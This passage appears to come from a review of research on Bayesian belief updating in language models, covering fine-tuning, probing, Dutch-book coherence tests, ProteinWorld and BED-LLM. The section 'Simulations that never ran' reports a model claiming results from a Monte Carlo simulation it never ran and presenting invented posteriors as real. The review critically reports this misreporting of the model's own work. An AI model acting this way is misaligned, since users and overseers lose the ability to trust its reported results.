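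The teacher's prior also matters. Gemma reached 76% when the Bayesian Assistant started from equal probabilities, 71% when it started from Gemma's own initial assumptions, and 66% when it started from the opposite of those. All three are far above the 37% Gemma reached without training, so training helps even when the teacher's prior is wrong, though by up to ten points less.

Training on choices also improved the models' stated ratings of the user's preferences. When Qiu and colleagues applied the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule to these ratings, the accuracy of the resulting recommendations rose from 48% to 72% for Gemma and from 47% to 72% for Llama. For Qwen it rose only from 34% to 36%, even though the model's own recommendations improved by 31 points. When they instead trained Gemma only to state the Bayesian Assistant's best estimate of the preferences, recommendations based on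 its ratings reached 79% accuracy, but its own recommendations reached only 55%. Training on both choices and estimates brought these figures to 79% and 78%, close to the Bayesian Assistant's 81%.

### Users who don't follow their own preferences

In another test, 500 people acting as users stated their preferences and then picked flights. Only about 60% of their picks matched their stated preferences. The untrained models did well with these users from the start because most people prefer cheap flights, but only the trained models improved over the rounds.

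With human users, and with simulated users who made between 10% and 60% of their choices at random, the trained Gemma did better than the Bayesian Assistant. Qiu and colleagues see this as an advantage of language models over purely symbolic programs. A simpler explanation is that the Bayesian Assistant had the wrong likelihood. It assumes that users always pick the best flight, so one careless choice permanently rules out their true preferences. If a user picks the best flight 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio should be 8, not infinity. A fair comparison would use a Bayesian program with that likelihood.

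### Recovering beliefs from the trained models

Correct recommendations don't show whether a model holds anything like a posterior. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the same trained models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. Two of the five researchers, Linlu Qiu and Tal Linzen, also worked on the original study.

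For each flight feature, a linear probe, a simple model that takes the network's internal states as input, was trained to predict the Bayesian Assistant's posterior probabilities for the five possible weights. If the internal states contain that information in an accessible form, the probe's output should be close to these probabilities. The table shows the main results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Measure | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Trained on correct answers | For comparison |
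|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that match the Bayesian Assistant's | 84% | 69% | 33% by chance |
| KL divergence of recovered beliefs from the Bayesian Assistant's, after four rounds | 0.25 | 0.40 | about 0.66 for equal probabilities |
| Correlation between the recovered update and the Bayesian Assistant's | 0.59 | 0.53 | 1 if perfect |
| Score when researchers replace the beliefs | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.5 for a model that never changes its answer |
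| Match if the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule uses the recovered beliefs | 86% | 78% | 100% if perfect |

The third row comes closest to measuring updating. Tsvilodub and colleagues took the difference between the internal states after the third and fourth rounds and checked how well it predicted the change in the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs. The two kinds of training differ much less on this measure than in accuracy. As in Imran and colleagues' coherence test, the correlation doesn't show whether the updates are the right size. One hint comes from users who made some random choices. The recovered beliefs were far too confident for these users, and Tsvilodub and colleagues had to shrink the beliefs' log probabilities to about a fifth to match the Bayesian Assistant's. They suspect the overconfidence comes from training the probes on users who never made random choices.

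A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To check for this, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the internal states from the 500 conversations with the strongest evidence for a given preference, such as short flights, and mixed this average into the states of other conversations. If the model's recommendations depend on the recovered beliefs, they should change exactly when the Bayesian Assistant's would. The recommendations of the Gemma model trained on Bayesian guesses mostly followed this pattern, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The recommendations of the model trained on correct answers barely changed. But the researchers chose which layers and positions to alter by testing the first model, so the second may represent its beliefs elsewhere.

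The last row of the table explains the title. The model trained on Bayesian guesses matches the Bayesian Assistant in 84% of cases on its own, and in 86% when a program makes the best choice from its recovered beliefs. The model therefore chooses nearly as well as its beliefs allow, and its remaining errors come mainly from the beliefs. The model trained on correct answers gains nine percentage points from the program, so its beliefs contain information that it doesn't use when choosing. "As Bayesian as their beliefs allow" refers to the step from beliefs to choices and doesn't imply that the beliefs are correct. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is not a genuine Bayesian decision-maker.

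Even this limited claim is less secure than the title implies. A linear probe finds only part of the information in a network, and if a better probe raised the 86%, that would mean the model wasn't making full use of its beliefs. The claim also fits Llama better than Qwen. After Bayesian teaching, the program adds three points for Llama but seven for Qwen, slightly more than the six it adds for Qwen after training on correct answers. Replacing the beliefs had almost no effect on Qwen's recommendations.

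### A general procedure or a policy for recommendations?

The trained models do several things that a memorised policy for flights would not. After training on flights with four features, they handle flights with two to eight, and part of their skill carries over to hotels and real products. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not change their average match with the Bayesian Assistant, as exchangeability requires, though the average could hide changes in individual recommendations.

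The transfer is incomplete, however. Hotels have the same structure as flights, with four features and 624 users, and the Bayesian Assistant does equally well on both. The trained models did 9 or 10 points worse on hotels, keeping two-thirds to three-quarters of the improvement they had made on flights. A procedure that depended only on the problem's structure would have kept all of it. In web shopping, models trained directly on shopping conversations reached 81% to 84%, compared with 69% to 73% for those trained on flights. For Qwen, the difference between the two kinds of flight training was no longer statistically significant.

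Some of the improvement in shopping may also have little to do with accumulating evidence. The trained Gemma already led its untrained version by 13 points after the first round, and by 19 after the fifth. The training could have taught the model to make better use of the first choice and to match products to preferences, which are useful skills but don't amount to learning to update.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested how the model combines evidence across rounds. They blocked some of the attention between rounds to isolate two possible methods. When the model could only pass a running belief from one round to the next, its match with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When it could only attend directly to all the earlier choices at the end, the match fell to 68%. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but the result suggests that the model mostly uses the earlier choices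 directly instead of updating a stored posterior.

The training seems to have produced a fairly general way of inferring preferences from choices. We don't know whether it produced a general updating procedure, because every test involved a user picking among options. The simplest check would be to give the trained models problems about Edwards's bags of poker chips or a test with a stated error rate, and see whether a and b had moved towards 1. There is little reason to expect this, since the training examples involved eliminating candidates and never required a model to weigh a likelihood ratio of 4 against a prior.

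### Training beliefs and decisions separately

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, treat belief and choice as separate targets for training. They ask a model for the probability of an event and, separately, for a decision whose costs they state. They then split the cost of a bad decision into two parts:

total regret = belief loss + optimization residual

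Belief loss is the expected loss of the action implied by the model's stated probability, minus that of the best action. The optimization residual is the expected loss of the action the model actually takes, minus that of the implied action. Suppose the true probability of hail is 40%, a false alarm has a loss of 3 and a missed storm has a loss of 7. A warning is worthwhile when the probability is above 30%. Here, warning has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, compared with 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for not warning. If the model states 20%, the implied action is not to warn, so its belief loss is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. If it warns anyway, it takes the best action, so its residual is −1 and its total regret, the sum of the two, is zero.

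Sun and colleagues first used this split to diagnose existing models on tables of past cases. With high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made perfect decisions on the simplest tables, but with five features they lost some value, mainly through belief loss. Part of that loss may not be an updating error, because the researchers didn't tell the models in the prompt that the outcome depended only on how many features were present. Belief loss fell when the researchers scored the answers against a rule based on which features were present.

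They then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on three kinds of evidence: tables, weather descriptions and clinical notes. For beliefs, the reward was 1 minus the squared distance between the stated probability and the true posterior. This is close to the Brier-score training that Igoe and colleagues used, but it requires a known posterior. For decisions, the reward depended on regret.

Training on beliefs alone reduced belief loss in all three tasks, but decisions made in a separate conversation improved much less. Decisions improved more when the stated probability was still in the prompt. Training on decisions alone greatly improved decisions but only slightly improved probabilities, and its benefit shrank if the model had to state a probability first. Training on both kinds of example improved both skills, whether or not the questions came in the same conversation. A fourth method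 rewarded the model for stating an accurate probability and then for acting on it. This method worked best when the test used the same two-step format. Sun and colleagues found broadly the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B.

This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that training Gemma only to state preferences improved its ratings far more than its recommendations. The gains also carried over to costs that were not in the training data. But Sun and colleagues trained a separate version of the model for each kind of evidence, so their main results don't show whether a model trained on weather reports would do better on clinical notes.

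They suggest that training on decisions teaches a shortcut that bypasses beliefs, but the shortcut may bypass only the stated probability, as seems to have happened with Qwen in the flight task. The costs in their experiments put the threshold for action at nine levels, from 10% to 90%. A model that chooses well at all nine must distinguish a 35% chance from a 55% one, because the right action differs at thresholds of 40% and 50%. Its decisions therefore place the probability within a ten-point range, whatever number it writes when asked.

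## Computing posteriors with reasoning and code

Fine-tuning changes how a model updates, but a cheaper option is to leave the weights alone and let the model calculate, either by reasoning in text before it answers or by writing and running a program. Filbry and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how much each method helps. They first checked whether a model's credences obey the basic rules of probability, because comparing them with a posterior is of little use if they don't.

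### Dutch books

The check looks for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose exactly one of two outcomes will occur, and an agent gives them credences of 0.6 and 0.5. If the agent treats its credences as fair prices, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first outcome occurs, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on the second. It spends $1.10 and gets back $1, so it loses 10 cents whichever outcome occurs. A Dutch book exists if and only if the agent's credences break the axioms of probability.

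Filbry and colleagues took questions about future events from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and built ten scenarios for each of three requirements:

- the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%;
- passing a higher threshold can't be more probable than passing a lower one;
- two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

When asked in separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. It also gave Russia an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of the Donbass, but a 60% chance of controlling at least 70%. Violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and requirement. Within a single conversation, they fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model that doesn't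 reason before answering, also improved markedly.

The single-conversation result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% only has to subtract it from 100%. This ability is enough for Filbry and colleagues' later tests, where the model gives a whole distribution in one reply.

The rates across conversations probably overstate the incoherence, because any difference, however small, counts as a violation. Random sampling can produce small differences even when the wording is identical. Some pairs of descriptions also refer to different events. For example, Qwen gave a 70% chance that courts would "block" certain postal-voting restrictions and a 60% chance that they would "strike down" them. That counts as a violation, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

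In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked, instead of counting violations. This profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the credences coherent, measured by the largest change to any one credence. For the credences of 0.6 and 0.5, the profit is 5 cents per dollar staked, and lowering each credence by five percentage points removes it.

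They asked 15 models about 14 logically related events concerning a stock's return the next day, each in a separate conversation. The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The most coherent model was therefore typically off by a fraction of a percentage point, and the least coherent by much more. The other 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, fell in between.

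Sampling noise explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking about all 14 events in one query almost eliminated the incoherence, which agrees with the Oxford result. Irrelevant remarks, including one that the user had drunk coffee that morning, increased it. Instructions to calculate didn't reliably help. The answers became more coherent when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range, but much less coherent when it told the model to count those frequencies itself and then apply its judgment.

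### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

The main experiments use two environments. In Twenty Questions, a model has to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. No external source gives the probability of each answer for each animal, so the model's judgments are checked for consistency with each other. As an invented example, suppose both answers so far are "yes". Asked about each question separately, the model gives those answers probabilities of 90% and 80% for an otter, and 90% and 40% for a beaver. Multiplying gives 0.72 and 0.36, so with equal priors the otter should have a probability of 67%. The model also rates how well each animal fits all the answers together. If it gives the otter 95% and the beaver 90%, the otter's share is only 51%, and the model has failed to combine its own likelihoods.

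ProteinWorld provides an external reference for checking a model's posteriors. A program generates eight classes of protein, each with eight measurable attributes, and six experiments that provide information about them. The names are fictional and the numbers are random, so a model can't recall the answers from its training. The prompt gives the prior and every distribution. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and the attribute follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the class.

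Filbry and colleagues work through a smaller example with four classes, in which an experiment gives a reading of −1.47. The likelihood of a class is the height of its normal curve at that reading. Because the priors are equal, each class's posterior is its likelihood divided by the sum of all four likelihoods.

| Class | Mean | Variance | Likelihood | Correct posterior | Gemma 4 31B without reasoning |
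|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.78 | 0.43 | 0.354 | 96.7% | 64.3% |
| Nebulase | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.012 | 3.3% | 35.7% |
| Thalassogen | 1.23 | 0.21 | almost 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Cryovitin | −0.12 | 0.02 | almost 0 | 0% | 0% |

Gemma ranked the classes correctly but gave the evidence too little weight. The reading favours Xylocorein over Nebulase by 29 to 1, but Gemma's odds were 1.8 to 1, which corresponds to an evidence coefficient b of 0.17.

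The measure of error is the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the Bayesian one:

divergence = Σ over hypotheses of Bayesian probability × log (Bayesian probability / model's probability)

The divergence in the example is 0.32, using natural logarithms. It takes the two distributions in the opposite order from Zellner's measure of lost information, which makes it especially sensitive to hypotheses that the model wrongly rules out. A credence of zero would make the divergence infinite, so the researchers raise any credence below one in a million to one in a million.

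They also measure how much bad updating hurts the model in practice. A Bayesian agent plays the same game from the start, and the measure is the difference between the probabilities that the agent and the model give to the true answer. Both choose experiments by expected information gain, so a model with bad credences can both misread the results and choose less useful experiments.

### What reasoning changes

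Without reasoning, all five models diverged substantially from the Bayesian posterior within a few experiments. Three were recent open models (Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B) and two were older ones (Qwen 2.5 32B and Phi-4). In both environments, the probability they gave to the true answer ended at least 30 percentage points below the Bayesian agent's. The weaker models identified almost none of the animals, and in ProteinWorld their answers were no better than chance.

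Chen and colleagues found that exact updating often predicts worse than a model's heuristic, but in Twenty Questions the Bayesian agent used the model's own likelihoods and did far better. The results probably differ because language models have fairly accurate likelihoods for facts such as whether an otter swims, so an exact calculation carries forward few errors.

The three recent models can also reason before they answer. With reasoning, their divergence in the simple version of ProteinWorld was close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. In its written reasoning for the example above, it listed the means and variances, calculated the four likelihoods one at a time, and normalised them to get exactly the right posterior. The remaining errors across models came from arithmetic slips or running out of space before finishing.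 The models also kept rechecking correct answers for thousands of tokens, which would use a lot of compute in a long series of experiments.

Reasoning also helped all three models in Twenty Questions, but less completely. The best, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten answers. Part of this improvement may come from a difference in how the probabilities were measured. Filbry and colleagues used token probabilities of "yes" and "no" for models that didn't reason, and written probabilities for those that did. A token probability near 100% can reflect a confident choice of the likelier answer, as in the coin experiments, so the two sets of results aren't fully comparable. In ProteinWorld the models wrote out their probabilities in both conditions, so the benefit of reasoning is clearer there.

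### Simulations that never ran

The hard version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the likelihood. Attributes depend on one another through squares and other nonlinear functions, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several attributes. The likelihood of a result is its average probability over all the attribute values a class could have. The standard way to estimate this average is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random sets of attribute values and averages the probability of the result across them.

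Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised without prompting that it couldn't solve the problem exactly, and it chose Monte Carlo simulation instead. It couldn't run a program, but it described drawing the samples, claimed to have a reliable estimate, and gave a posterior based on simulation results that didn't exist. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned about which classes could plausibly have produced the experimental results. The table shows its answers for an example with four classes, equal priors and two experimental results.

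| Class | Correct posterior | Invented simulation | Told not to simulate | With code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

The two answers without code rank differently depending on the measure. The divergence is about 1.1 for the invented simulation and 4.9 for the reasoned answer, because the reasoned answer rules out two hypotheses that are still possible. But the reasoned answer has the smaller total variation distance, the measure the coin section used for film ratings (42 against 59 on a scale of 0 to 100). The divergence is probably the better guide for a long investigation, since Bayes' rule can never raise a hypothesis's probability from zero.

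The reasoned answer went wrong by treating improbable results as impossible. Gemini correctly identified that one attribute is almost certainly negative in Luminase and Somatoplexin, and that a negative value makes the second result unlikely. But a Luminase protein would still produce that result about one time in ten. The two results together favour Chronocortin over Luminase by only 2.2 to 1, and Gemini treated this as conclusive. Filbry and colleagues put the error down to the variance of the attribute, which could make it positive. This can't be the explanation for Luminase, whose attribute is five standard deviations below zero.

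With access to Python, Gemini wrote and ran the simulation it had previously only described. Its program drew a million samples per class, in the right order of dependence, and its answers were within about 1.4 percentage points of the reference. Across all runs, the divergence and the gap to the Bayesian agent fell almost to zero.

The invented simulation is dangerous in practice because a user who sees only the final probabilities can't tell them from real output. Gemma 4 31B didn't invent a simulation. It correctly identified that it couldn't run code and used a rough approximation instead. The Gemini model is also more than a year old, so newer models may behave differently.

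### Calculating a posterior and weighing evidence

These are strong results, but they cover only part of updating. ProteinWorld supplies the prior, the distributions and the experimental results, so the model only has to recognise the structure and calculate. Everyday evidence rarely comes with such numbers. Twenty Questions is closer to ordinary judgment because the model has to provide its own likelihoods. But most questions about animals have clear answers, so the game mainly involves eliminating candidates, much like the flight task. Neither environment tests whether a model can tell that evidence deserves a likelihood ratio of 3 rather than 30.

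Filbry and colleagues conclude more broadly that models with suitable tools could already make complex belief updates in scientific discovery. A good argument for their view is that Bayes' rule specifies what the credence should be, but not how to arrive at it. Nobody calls a statistician irrational for needing a computer to find a posterior, and people who answer the cab problem correctly usually do so with pencil and paper. On this view, rational updating requires calculating when the answer matters, and a model's quick answer is no more relevant than a statistician's first guess. Gemini chose its method without prompting, which suggests that it can recognise at least some problems that call for calculation.

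The argument is convincing for problems that supply the necessary numbers. It also means that results from models answering without reasoning, including many in earlier sections, are weak evidence of what the same models could do if they reasoned first. But a model also has to identify when a problem calls for calculation, and the ProteinWorld prompt makes this obvious by listing distributions and asking for probabilities. The models Li and Rui tested often neglected a stated base rate until the prompt used the word "compute".

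More reasoning may not help when the numbers are missing. Models that reasoned about biological experiments still seemed to overreact, and *Martingale Score* found that reasoning tends to entrench a first opinion. Code can't fix a bad likelihood either, since an exact calculation carries the error into the posterior. A better test of the broader claim would remove the distributions from ProteinWorld and give the model past measurements to estimate them from.

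### Keeping the calculation outside the model

Some researchers respond to poor updating by taking it out of the model's hands. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a program that plays Twenty Questions with a language model as one of its components. Each turn has four steps:

1. The model lists candidate answers that seem to fit the replies so far.
2. The program checks every candidate against every earlier reply, using the model's probability for that reply given that candidate. It drops any candidate for which one of these is below 20%, and gives the survivors equal probability.
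3. The model proposes up to 15 questions.
4. The program calculates each question's expected information gain and asks the best one.

The gain from a question is the uncertainty about the reply minus the uncertainty that would remain if the player knew the target. In one example, the target is a famous man born in the 20th century, and "Is this person European?" has a gain of 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but knowing who he is would barely reduce that uncertainty, so the gain is only 0.01 bits.

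The second step is a rough version of Bayes' rule. A candidate that makes a reply 25% probable gets the same weight as one that makes it 95% probable, if both pass the check. Choudhury and colleagues chose this compromise because full Bayesian updating would need too many calls to the model. They also found the models' own updating unreliable. In one game, GPT-4o mini had learned that the person was male and associated with civil rights, but its 15 candidates still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks until the check removed them.

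The table shows how often each method found the right animal, out of 100.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reasoning before each question | BED-LLM without the check | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 62% | 25% | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 55% | 18% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 19% | 25% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 40% | 33% | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 35% | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 45% | 51% | 46% | 95% |

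The most informative column is the fourth, which keeps the calculation of information gain but uses the model's candidates unchecked. For three of the six models, it does worse than a plain prompt. Choosing questions carefully doesn't help when the credences used to choose them conflict with the evidence. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the full method took about two and a half hours to play the 100 games, compared with 26 minutes for a plain prompt.

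All these models are old, and Filbry and colleagues tested whether newer ones still need a program like BED-LLM. They rebuilt BED-LLM for the three recent open models and compared it with a single prompt to the same models with reasoning switched on. The single prompt matched BED-LLM and in places did better. Filbry and colleagues conclude that such programs may no longer be necessary.

This is good evidence that recent models can carry out much of BED-LLM's procedure themselves, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. The test used only 40 animals, so each success rate has a standard error of up to eight percentage points, and the test could miss a moderate advantage for either method. It also left out the famous people and miscellaneous things, on which Choudhury and colleagues had lower success rates. The prompt included instructions to list possible animals, propose questions and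 calculate the information gain of each, so the model was still following BED-LLM's procedure, but within its own reasoning.

Keeping credences outside the model also has benefits that don't depend on how well the model updates. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated people whose opinions a program stores as probabilities. A language model interprets what each agent hears and writes what the agent says, but every change of opinion goes through a Bayesian rule, so researchers can control and audit the changes. For scientific work, Filbry and colleagues similarly recommend letting the model reason and run code while keeping an explicit record of its credences, so that they stay consistent between conversations and people can inspect them.

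*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) goes further and argues that language models can't reach superhuman intelligence unless their knowledge takes the form of explicit propositions with coherent probabilities. Otherwise, it claims, their credences attach to phrasings rather than meanings. The paper says a pure language model would refute this argument if its credences stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation and when it combined them across related cases. The separate-conversation tests measure something close to part of this, and so far no model has passed them. GPT-OSS-120B came close on one kind of question, with an average error of 0.2 percentage points, but a remark about coffee made it less coherent.
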